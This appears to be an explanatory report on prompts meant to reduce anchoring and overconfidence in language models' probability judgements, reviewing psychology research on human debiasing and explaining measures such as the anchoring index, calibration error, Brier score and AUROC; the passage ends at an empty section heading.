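# Debiasing prompts for anchoring and overconfidence in language models' probability judgements

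## What are debiasing prompts meant to correct?

A debiasing prompt is an instruction, or a change in how a question is laid out, meant to reduce a known error of judgement in a language model's answers (language models are the systems behind products like ChatGPT and Claude). The prompts in this report target two errors in the probabilities that models give. In anchoring, the answer shifts toward a number shown beforehand. In overconfidence, the model states more certainty than its accuracy justifies. Researchers copied many of these prompts from methods that psychologists had developed for people.

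Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, asked several models a hundred yes-or-no questions. One, from the forecasting site Metaculus, was whether the social network X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. A user could ask that question in four ways.

- Plainly, with a request for a probability between 0% and 100%.
- After a suggested number. The user first writes that a random-number generator has produced 70%, asks whether the true probability is higher or lower, and only then asks the plain question.
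- With a warning about anchoring. Schoenegger and colleagues' wording was "Ensure that your prediction is not influenced by initial values or assumptions."
- With a request for reasons against the first answer. Once the model has replied, the user writes "Could you be wrong?", the wording that Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, proposes, and then asks for a final probability.

None of these versions adds a fact about X's finances. Suppose the model answers 5% to the plain question, 15% when the request suggests 70%, and 8% when a warning is added to that same request. The warning changed the answer, but we can't tell from this one question whether it made the answer more accurate, because all three figures are compatible with the company either going bankrupt or surviving. The difference between changing a probability and improving it matters throughout the research on these prompts.

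### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

A probability judgement is a number that a model gives for how likely a statement or answer is to be true, or a future event is to happen. The X question concerns an event, but a model can also answer a factual question and then judge how likely its own answer is to be correct. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) gave models trivia and science questions and asked them to "Provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct".

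Confidence in a trivia answer and the probability of a future event are both percentages, but they differ in two ways. First, the trivia answer may have been in the model's training data, whereas a forecast is a fair test only if the outcome could not have been. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore chose questions that resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. Second, a 5% probability that X will go bankrupt is a firm forecast that it won't, while 5% confidence in a trivia answer means the answer is close to worthless. Overconfidence about answers therefore produces numbers that are too high, and overconfidence about yes-or-no events produces numbers too close to 0% or 100%. A prompt that works as intended should lower confidence in answers and move event probabilities toward 50%.

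Some experiments ask about statements that have no true answer to check against, so researchers test whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, describes an invented man called Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asks how likely it is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. This cannot be more likely than that he drives a long-haul truck, whether or not he belongs to a club.

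### Stated confidence and token probability

Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, is a probability that the model writes in its reply, such as "Probability: 0.8". Confidence can also be calculated from the probabilities the model computes as it writes. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.36. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.6.

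Kim and Kang obtain a stated confidence and a token probability for the same answer. Tian and colleagues' prompt asks the model to write a guess and then a probability. The probability it writes is the stated confidence, and the token probability comes from the tokens of the guess. The two need not agree. A token probability measures how likely the exact words are given the text before them, so a correct answer with several natural wordings splits its probability among them, and the same answer gets a different token probability after a bare question than after a prompt that also asks for confidence. The stated confidence is also generated text, so anything else in the request can influence it.

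Most studies of debiasing prompts use stated confidence, partly because many commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities. Tian and colleagues had to estimate them by asking each question ten times and counting how often each answer came back. The other reason is that users, and other programs that act on a model's output, have only the generated text to rely on, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

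Requests for a model's confidence have no standard wording, though. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) lists requests that differ only in whether they say "probability" or "confidence" and whether the scale runs to 1, 10 or 100%. Even the "plain" question in an experiment is therefore one of many possible wordings.

### Anchoring, overconfidence and calibration

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes anchoring as an irrelevant number shifting a later judgement toward itself. Experimenters present this number, called the anchor, in two main ways, which Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) adopted from psychology in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. In the first, the model says whether a quantity is higher or lower than the anchor, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2500 fjords, and then gives its own estimate. In the second,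 the model reads an unrelated remark containing the anchor, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114," and then estimates something like the weight of a pelican without being asked to compare the two numbers.

These examples involve estimating quantities, as do many of the anchoring tests on language models. Unlike a count of fjords, a probability must lie between 0 and 1, and a prompt that removes an anchor's effect on a model's estimate of a quantity may not do the same for a probability.

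Following a suggested number is sometimes right. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to predict the temperature in Ottawa and showed them a forecast attributed to "Tom", a player of a prediction game. They treat a shift toward Tom's figure as bias, yet someone who knew nothing else about the weekend's weather might reasonably give Tom some weight. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that can deliberately give the model the current price on a prediction market as its starting estimate. An anchor can thus be informative or carry no evidence about the answer. Jhang separates the two cases by showing identical numbers under different labels, once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference source. A good debiasing prompt would stop the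 model from shifting toward the random number but still let it use the reference figure.

Measuring overconfidence requires comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. If a model answers a hundred trivia questions with an average stated confidence of 90% and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration is the broader notion of agreement between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true. Of all the answers that a calibrated model rates at 70%, about 70% are correct. Calibration is a property of many judgements together, and it is separate from accuracy. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model that assigns 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

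A prompt can appear to work without improving the model's judgement of individual answers. Suppose an instruction makes the model in the trivia example subtract 20 points from every confidence figure. Its average confidence would then match its accuracy, but it would be no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The same instruction would make a model underconfident if its confidence was already about right.

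### Five kinds of debiasing prompt

Schoenegger and colleagues compared 37 prompts with a plain control, and other teams have added their own. Most prompts aimed at anchoring or overconfidence fall into five kinds.

| Kind of prompt | Sample wording | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about a bias | "Be cautious of overconfidence by carefully considering uncertainties in your prediction." | Schoenegger and colleagues |
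| Instruction to ignore a number | "please ignore it when you are answering the question" | Lou and Sun |
| Request for counter-reasons or reflection | "Could you be wrong?" | Hills |
| Request for base rates or step-by-step reasoning | "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" | Schoenegger and colleagues |
| Changed answer format | "Give 5 probability estimates that the statement is true, each with a weight" | Jhang |

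Warning a model about a bias assumes that the error is a lapse of attention. *BiasFreeBench* (2025), which deals with social prejudice rather than numbers, calls the technique "Self-Awareness": the user names the type of bias, and the model is supposed to answer without it. This can work only if the model is able to produce a better answer and work out how far to adjust. A warning about overconfidence implies that the model should lower its confidence, but not by how much. The right amount depends on the model's past record, which the prompt does not contain. Huang and colleagues use a vaguer prompt that asks the model to "think carefully and cautiously" about the question without naming any bias.

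An instruction to ignore a number is more specific. It assumes that the model can work out what it would have said if the number had never appeared. But the number is still in the text from which the model computes its reply, so telling the model to disregard it is not the same as leaving it out, a distinction that Jhang also draws. A user who knows that a number is irrelevant can delete it instead. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tries nearly the opposite of ignoring by making the model restate every number in the request before it answers, which makes sense if an anchor influences the answer unnoticed. Some prompts also combine different kinds of instruction. Lou and Sun's template for ignoring an expert's figure asks the model to set out its principles first, so any effect could come from either instruction.

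Prompts that ask for counter-reasons rest on a different diagnosis, that the model has learned relevant information but leaves it out of its answer. Hills argues that models learn a great deal about objections and contrary evidence during training, but tend to produce the popular, stereotyped answer unless something in the conversation calls for the rest. Consider-the-opposite prompts ask for reasons why a first answer or a suggested number might be wrong. Schoenegger and colleagues' "premortem" is a two-sided version that tells the model to imagine that the event has happened and explain why, then to imagine that it has not. Other prompts ask the model only to review its reasoning and correct any mistakes it finds. Lou and Sun also try showing a high and a low anchor together so that they offset each other, though this changes the information in the request as well as the instructions. Even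 after listing good objections, the model still has to determine how much each one should change the probability.

Prompts that ask for base rates or step-by-step reasoning are meant to correct a supposed fault in how the model reaches its answer. A base rate is the frequency of similar events in the past. For X, it is how often large private companies go bankrupt in a given year. Asking for it first is meant to keep the model from giving too much weight to the details of the case. Schoenegger and colleagues tell the model to start from the base rate and adjust from there, so the remedy is itself a deliberate anchor. Its value depends on the model recalling a sensible frequency for a sensible class of events.

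Step-by-step instructions, usually called chain-of-thought prompts, are based on an analogy with the dual-process theory of human thinking, in which quick intuition produces biases and slow deliberation can override them. Huang and colleagues use the theory to explain why reasoning might weaken an anchor. Kraishan tests the analogy's prediction that bias should shrink as a model deliberates more. The analogy also matters for reasoning models, because they are trained to write out long deliberations before answering, whether or not the user asks.

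Changing the answer format alters how the user gets a number from the model without changing the model's attention or knowledge. Tian and colleagues ask for several guesses with a probability for each, reasoning that a model will be less sure of its top answer after naming alternatives. They also try having the model give its answer in one message and its probability in the next. Jhang's format for Tomasz requires five estimates and five weights that add up to 1. In one recorded reply, the estimates ran from 0.5% to 5% and their weighted average was 1.925%. The hope is that an average will be steadier than a single figure, which is partly a matter of chance and hides a spread of plausible values. This hope has a clearer basis when the estimates are independent. Jhang's five come from a single reply, in which the model writes each estimate with the earlier ones in view, so an anchor that pulled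 the first may well have pulled the other four.

Asking for each probability in a separate request keeps an earlier answer from anchoring a later one. But the model then cannot compare its answers, so it might miss an inconsistency it would otherwise have noticed. Jhang uses both formats, asking about the truck, the club and their combination in separate requests and also in a single request.

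## What reduces anchoring and overconfidence in people?

Psychologists tested most of these remedies on people decades before anyone tried them on language models. In the best-known anchoring experiment, published in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the number 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. The anchoring index, which is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors, was therefore 20/55, or 0.36. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

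Expertise does little to reduce anchoring. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment on trial judges who averaged more than 15 years of experience. A computer science student, playing the prosecutor, demanded a sentence of either 12 or 34 months for the same crime. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer.

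Tversky and Kahneman thought that anchoring also explained why people give ranges that are too narrow, a common form of overconfidence. They argued that when people are asked for a range that is 98% likely to contain the Dow Jones average on a future date, they start from a best guess and move too little in each direction. In most of the studies Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, the true value fell outside such ranges about 30% of the time instead of 2%.

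If overconfidence comes from anchoring on a best guess, one remedy might reduce both errors. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) tested this idea. People who write down a best guess before giving a range have an obvious anchor, so they should be at least as overconfident as people who give only the range. They were less overconfident. Showing people somebody else's guess pulled their estimates toward it but made them no more overconfident. Anchoring can therefore occur without increasing overconfidence, so a remedy that works on one needs to be tested separately on the other.

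### Two explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon, perhaps at the first value they find plausible. Epley and Gilovich (2001) argued that this happens with anchors people come up with themselves. To estimate the freezing point of vodka, for example, someone may start from 0°C for water and adjust downward, knowing that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature. If people stop too soon, paying them for accuracy or warning them about the error should get them to adjust further. Epley and Gilovich reported in 2005 that payments and warnings helped with self-generated anchors, but not with anchors that an experimenter supplied.

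In most anchoring experiments, the experimenter supplies the anchor, just as a user does by putting a number in a prompt. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that adjustment can't explain why a plausible anchor affects estimates, because people have no reason to adjust away from a value that already seems acceptable. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues go further in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reporting no evidence that people adjust from anchors in a single direction.

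Strack and Mussweiler's alternative is called selective accessibility. On this account, people asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks check whether 40,000 could be right. That brings expensive cars to mind, and those cars are still fresh in their minds when they estimate the price. Mussweiler and Strack tested this by giving people a word-recognition task after the comparison. People recognised words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW" faster after a high anchor, and words associated with cheap cars faster after a low one.

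The remedy, then, is to get people to recall facts that don't fit the anchor. Effort alone might increase anchoring if people use it to find more facts that do fit. Chapman and Johnson found that people who had more information about the target during the comparison showed more anchoring.

Selective accessibility doesn't explain every case of anchoring either. Wilson and colleagues (1996) had people copy out five pages of numbers between 4421 and 4579, then estimate how many students at the University of Virginia would get cancer within 40 years. Their estimates were higher than those of people who had copied words, although the task didn't involve comparing the answer with those numbers.

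### Arguing against the anchor

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested the remedy on 60 car mechanics and dealers in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*. An experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to each expert's workplace and asked whether a dent was worth fixing. He told some experts that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks, and others that it should sell for 5,000, then asked whether that figure was too high or too low. He also told half of the experts that a friend disagreed with the figure, and asked them what argued against it. Finally, every expert estimated the car's value.

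| | Average estimate after 5,000 marks | Average estimate after 2,800 marks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counter-arguments | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| Counter-arguments | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

Counter-arguments cut the gap by two-thirds, but it is much less clear whether they made the estimates more accurate. Before the experiment, an independent expert had judged that a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the car and sell it for 4,500. The only average in the table between those prices is 3,563, from experts who saw the high anchor and gave no counter-arguments. One person's valuation is not the true price, but the example shows how a remedy can reduce anchoring without obviously improving the answers.

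The friend's opinion is also a problem, because it gave experts a reason to move away from the anchor even if they couldn't think of an argument against it. Mussweiler and Strack reply that experts who gave more arguments against the high anchor tended to give lower estimates. But that correlation fell short of conventional significance, and they found no such relationship for the low anchor.

In their second experiment, 31 students judged the probability that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the probability that the opposition leader Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. The students first compared each probability with 20% or 80%, after being told that these figures were random. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. Arguments for the event raised the students' probabilities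 and arguments against it lowered them. But the 80% anchor still produced higher answers than the 20% anchor in all three groups, and the gap did not differ reliably between groups.

The anchor still affected students' estimates when they argued for or against the event. The arguments had a separate effect, which can offset the anchor when it runs in the opposite direction but can also overcorrect. Students who saw 80% and argued against the event gave lower probabilities than students who saw 20% and argued for it. With about ten students in each combination, this is only weak evidence, but it is a reason to check whether a counter-argument has overcorrected.

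Mussweiler and Strack describe a cleaner result from Chapman and Johnson (1999), who used a similar question. Participants compared the chance of a Republican winning the next US presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number. The digits significantly affected the estimates of people who gave no reasons or gave a reason that agreed with the anchor. Giving one reason against the anchor eliminated the effect.

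### Arguing against one's own answer

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) applied the same idea to overconfidence twenty years before the car experiment. Participants chose between two answers to questions such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that they were right. They answered ten questions normally. Before answering ten more, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. The analysis covered 68 people.

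| | Ordinary questions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and participants did barely better than that on the ordinary questions. Listing reasons improved the score significantly, which is stronger evidence than a fall in confidence would be. Of the 6.3-point drop in overconfidence, 4 points came from getting more answers right and 2.3 from stating lower probabilities. The rise in right answers was not statistically significant by itself.

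To find out which reasons mattered, Koriat and colleagues had 200 new participants choose an answer and then write one reason supporting it, one contradicting it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people think of those anyway. Writing a contradicting reason significantly improved calibration, but overconfidence fell from 7.4 to 5.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

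Asking people for one supporting and one contradicting reason produced no significant improvement, which Koriat and colleagues had not expected. They noticed that the contradicting reason often just qualified the supporting one. Asking another 44 people for a reason in favour of each answer before they chose didn't help either. Prompts that ask a model to explain first why an event happened and then why it did not may have the same problem, since a request for both sides can still produce reasoning that mostly supports the favoured one.

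In the first experiment, participants' stated probabilities rose with the strength of their first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but were unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it. Koriat and colleagues infer that having to find contrary reasons lowers people's confidence in all their answers, while they still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers deserve more confidence. That is close to subtracting the same number of points from every answer. Participants did get somewhat better at giving higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, but the improvement was not significant.

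In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested two ways of getting people to consider the opposite possibility: explicit instructions, and materials that made that possibility more noticeable. Both methods corrected bias better than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The experiments covered how people assess new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Neither dealt with anchors or calibration, but the results support Koriat and colleagues' view that people need to be told where to look, and that trying harder is not enough.

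### Warnings, payments and training

Warnings do little to reduce anchoring. Wilson and colleagues told participants that the anchor might distort their answers, and in which direction, but this didn't reduce its effect. Offering a prize for the best estimate didn't help either.

Block and Harper had more success with overconfidence. They asked 100 students for ranges that were as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. Half of the students estimated familiar quantities, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, and half unfamiliar ones, such as the area of Singapore. Half of each group also read that people are usually too confident in such estimates, and then read the instruction "Be sure not to be overly confident in your knowledge."

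On the unfamiliar quantities, the warning raised the share of ranges that contained the true value from 28.7% to 38.3%, still well short of 50%. On the familiar ones, the share went from 49.3% to 54.3%. Those students were already well calibrated, so the warning may have made them slightly underconfident. It didn't bring the middle of the ranges closer to the true value in either group. In a preliminary experiment, telling people about the bias without telling them to avoid it had no effect.

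A likely reason warnings help with overconfidence but not anchoring is that overconfidence takes less knowledge to correct. People whose ranges are much too narrow will do better if they widen them by almost any amount, but to undo an anchor, they have to work out what they would have said without it.

Feedback can give people some of the information they lack about how large their errors are. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each and reported their calibration to them after every session. Among 12 participants who answered questions about as difficult as those in *Reasons for Confidence*, overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0. Almost all of the improvement came after the first report, and it did not carry over to tasks with different content. Koriat and colleagues infer that people had mostly learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they wrote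 down.

The largest test of training took place in the forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a competing research team, randomly assigned volunteers to receive probability training or not, then collected their forecasts of real political and economic events. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. The training included base rates, averaging several estimates and common biases, so the gain can't be credited to any one piece of advice. But accuracy did improve on events whose outcomes nobody knew in advance, and a debiasing prompt for forecasts would need to match that result.

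### Averaging a person's own estimates

Averaging two guesses from the same person can reduce error without the person having to recognise a bias. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. Half of them guessed again immediately, and the other half three weeks later. The average of the two guesses had about 6.5% less error than the first guess when the second came immediately, and about 16% less when it came after three weeks. The delay probably helped because people had forgotten their first guess and drew on somewhat different knowledge for the second.

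Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested a way to get a different second estimate from the same person without a delay. They asked people for the dates of historical events, then told some to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to estimate again. Averaging the two answers improved accuracy by about 4%. People who estimated again without these instructions gained almost nothing from averaging. Averaging with another person's estimate improved accuracy more than either method.

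Here, considering the opposite is used to produce a second answer to average with the first. The second answer doesn't have to be better, as long as its errors are different enough to cancel some of the first answer's. Averaging therefore does little to correct an anchor that has pulled both answers the same way.

### Spreading probability over every outcome

Another method is to have people consider all the possibilities at once. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided the range of possible answers into intervals and had people give a probability for each. The researchers then calculated a 90% range from those probabilities. These ranges were wider and contained the true answer more often than the 90% ranges that other participants gave directly. Haran and colleagues concluded that the method reduces overconfidence.

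Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, expected to confirm that it does but usually found the opposite. They had noticed that the earlier comparison was flawed because it measured confidence differently in the two groups. Someone facing eight sliders may put a little probability on each, even on outcomes they think are impossible, because the form seems to call for it. The range would then get wider while the person stayed just as confident. In ten preregistered studies, Hu and Simmons therefore asked every participant for a best guess and the same questions about confidence, but had only some of them fill in a distribution.

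In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Their predictions came within five points of the real score 37.7% of the time, but on average they put the chance of this at 60.5%. Fans who first filled in a probability distribution were about four percentage points more confident than those who went straight to the confidence questions. In another study, 1,816 people estimated things like the share of respondents who prefer Thanksgiving to Christmas. Filling in a distribution again raised confidence by four to five percentage points, whether people did it before or after making their best guess, and did not make the guesses more accurate. In some of the other studies, the distribution had no effect. Hu and Simmons argue that dividing up the probabilities tends to reinforce what people already believe.

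They also reproduced Haran and colleagues' wider ranges in most of the studies where they could check, so the disagreement is about what a wider range means. The method fails if the goal is to make people appropriately doubtful of their best guess. It might still be useful to someone who only needs a range that contains the truth more often, but a form that encourages wider ranges will also widen those that were already wide enough.

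### Which remedies have good support?

Asking people for reasons against a particular answer or number is the best-supported of the quick remedies, because it has reduced both anchoring and overconfidence. But the experimenters told people which answer or number to argue against, usually one question at a time, so nobody had to notice an anchor and decide to resist it. Mussweiler and Strack see an advantage in people not needing to know the direction or size of their bias. They also concede that someone who wrongly suspects a bias can make an accurate judgement worse by using the method.

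The evidence for probability training is stronger for forecasts of real events, because it comes from random assignment and several years of scored predictions. Averaging two estimates helps a little if something makes the second differ from the first, such as a delay or a search for mistakes. Warnings are worth trying against overconfidence when there is evidence that people are overconfident, but they have a poor record against anchors that someone else supplies. Filling in a probability distribution does not reliably make people less sure of their best guess.

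Motivation reduces anchoring most when people can work out the right answer. Kruglanski and Freund (1983) reduced anchoring by making participants more concerned about how others would evaluate them, but those participants judged the probability of combined events, which people can calculate from the probabilities of the parts. Wilson and colleagues' participants could not calculate their answers this way, and the prize did not reduce their anchoring.

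## How can one tell whether a prompt has reduced a bias?

Arguing against the anchor brought the car experts' valuations closer together without clearly making them more accurate. Tests of debiasing prompts can miss this difference, because the standard measure of anchoring only compares a model's answers with each other. It can show that an anchor has lost influence, but showing that the answers are more accurate requires comparing them with what turned out to be true.

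### Measuring an anchor's influence

The general formula for the anchoring index is:

anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index is the difference between a model's median answers after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. If a model's median estimate of an event's probability is 40% after it sees a random number of 20%, and 55% after it sees 80%, the index is 15/60, or 0.25. An index of 0 means the median answers were the same after both anchors, and 1 means they were as far apart as the anchors. Huang and colleagues, who take the measure from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, put the usual range for people at 0.4 to 0.6.

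The index can miss an anchor's influence if both anchors lie on the same side of the model's ordinary answer. Say a model gives an event a probability of 2% with no anchor, 10% after the 20% anchor and 12% after the 80% anchor. The index is only 0.03, although both anchors raised the answer at least fivefold. Jacowitz and Kahneman reduced this risk by first collecting estimates from people who saw no anchor, then using the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as anchors. A test on models can also include the question without an anchor, as Jhang does, or compare each anchored request with a matched control, as in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*.

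The index also doesn't measure how accurate the answers are. If a prompt moves the 40% and 55% in the first example to 70% and 76%, the index falls from 0.25 to 0.10, but both answers become less accurate if events of this kind happen about half the time.

Averaging across questions can also make random variation in a model's answers look like anchoring. On some questions the answers move away from the anchors, which makes the index negative, and Huang and colleagues average its absolute value. Two questions with indices of 0.1 and −0.1 then average 0.1 instead of 0. A prompt that only made the answers steadier would lower this average.

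### Why lower confidence is not always better

For a set of answers, overconfidence is a simple subtraction:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), eleven models averaged 88% confidence and got 79% of answers right, so they were overconfident by 9 points. The same subtraction works for a yes-or-no event if confidence is the probability the model gives to the outcome it considers likelier. For example, a 5% probability that the event will happen counts as 95% confidence that it won't.

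Overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose a model states 90% for sixty answers and gets 42 right (70%), then states 60% for forty answers and gets 32 right (80%). Its average confidence is 78% and its accuracy 74%, so it looks only 4 points overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancellation by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence:

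ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

Here the gap is 20 points in both groups, so the ECE is 0.20. Because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, Michael and colleagues report overconfidence alongside it. Measuring ECE also takes many answers, because in a small test much of it may be due to chance. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers a confidence of 70%, exactly seven will be right only about a quarter of the time.

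The Brier score needs no groups:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)², with the outcome coded as 1 or 0

Suppose a model always states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25. The table shows how the score changes if a prompt lowers the model's stated confidence to 70%, and how the same change affects a model that is right 90% of the time.

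| | Brier score if right 70% of the time | Brier score if right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Model says 90% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Model says 70% | 0.21 | 0.13 |

If a model always states a probability p and is right with frequency a, its average Brier score is (p − a)² + a(1 − a), where lower is better. A prompt that changes only the stated probability affects only (p − a)², the squared distance between confidence and accuracy. Lowering confidence by 20 points therefore helps a model that is overconfident by 20 points and harms a well-calibrated one by the same amount. A prompt can also lower an overconfident model's confidence too far. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.25 when it says 90%, and 0.25 again when it says 50%.

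The other part, a(1 − a), depends on how often the model is right, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. A prompt that scores 0.15 on easy questions may be worse than one that scores 0.20 on hard ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, or to events that happen than to events that don't. A common measure is AUROC, which Kim and Kang define as the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. Ties count as half, so a model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones scores 0.5, and a model that always gives right answers higher confidence scores 1.

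Each of these three invented models gets 70 of 100 answers right.

| Model's stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% for sixty answers (54 right) and 40% for forty (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 65% for every right answer and 55% for every wrong one | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

A model that always gives 70% and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Suppose another model gives 65% whenever it is right and 55% whenever it is wrong. Its calibration is very poor, but its discrimination is perfect, so someone with a record of its past answers could learn to read 65% as right and 55% as wrong. This wouldn't work for the first model, because it gives the same probability whether it is right or wrong.

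Subtracting 20 points from every confidence figure leaves AUROC unchanged, as long as no figure reaches zero, because the order of the answers stays the same. A prompt that improves ECE but not AUROC may therefore have done no more than a fixed correction would. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it is the best single measure for comparing prompts on the same questions, but it doesn't show which of the two has changed.

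Prompts can also change the answers, as listing reasons seemed to do in Koriat's first experiment. Kim and Kang point out that studies which change the prompt usually change the answer being scored as well. To test whether a prompt improves a model's judgement of its own answers, a researcher can collect the answers first and then ask for confidence in them with and without the prompt.

### When should a model follow a suggested number?

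Following a suggestion is an error only if it moves the model further than the evidence warrants. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, work out how far a suggestion should move the model on questions with four options. Suppose a source names the correct option with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its suggestion should multiply the odds of the option it names by 3r/(1 − r).

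If a model would otherwise give one of four options a 40% probability, and a source that is right 70% of the time suggests that option, the odds should rise sevenfold, which raises the probability to 82%. If the source is right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, the probability should stay at 40%. If the source is right 10% of the time, its suggestion is evidence against the option, and the probability should fall to 18%. Guo and colleagues found that two small models still shifted toward the suggestions of a source described as no better than chance.

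Such a calculation is harder when the source suggests a probability instead of an answer. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), a model reads that a source's past reports were accurate 95% or 55% of the time, then reads the source's probability for the next outcome in a series. Some versions add that the source based its estimate on observations, without giving the number. A 75% estimate from four observations deserves much less weight than one from four thousand, so the description doesn't determine how far the model should move its own estimate.

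Some tests can score only the direction in which a probability changes, not the size of the change. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, introduced the same sentence either with "Here is something else you learned" or with "Someone said that". Annotators had marked whether each sentence made a conclusion more or less likely, so Jhang could check whether the model's probability moved the right way. But they hadn't marked how much it should move, so Jhang doesn't claim that models moved too much or too little.

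Jhang's anchoring experiment avoids part of this problem by labelling identical numbers as either random or reliable. Jhang calculates an index for each label and subtracts the random index from the reliable one. Suppose a model starts with an index of 0.30 for random numbers and 0.60 for reliable ones. A prompt that changes these to 0.05 and 0.55 has removed most of the error and kept most of the model's use of the evidence. A prompt that reduces both to 0.05 has made the model ignore useful information, but the two prompts would look equally good in a test with only random numbers.

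The difference between the two indices measures how a model responds to a label, not how accurate it is. Jhang set the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5, so even the "reliable" figures were wrong, and a model that knew the answer would have been right to ignore them. A stricter test would use reliable sources whose figures are closer to the truth.

People don't always distinguish between sources of an anchor either. Langeborg and Eriksson (2016), in *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, gave 144 students anchors 30% above or below the true value. On general-knowledge questions, their average estimates were 1.17 times the true value after high anchors and 0.74 times after low ones, an anchoring index of about 0.72. Some students read that the anchors were random, some that they came from an expert, and some got no explanation. The effect's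 size did not differ reliably between these groups.

Langeborg and Eriksson explain that experimenters usually say an anchor is random because participants may otherwise assume that the experimenter had a good reason to mention the number and treat it as a clue. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) note that people rely on a number's precision only when they have no reason to doubt the speaker's cooperation or competence. If a user asks, without explanation, whether X's chance of bankruptcy is above or below 70%, a model could reasonably assume that the user had a good reason to choose that number. An experiment that doesn't say where the number came from therefore can't show that following it is a mistake.

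### How tests can mislead

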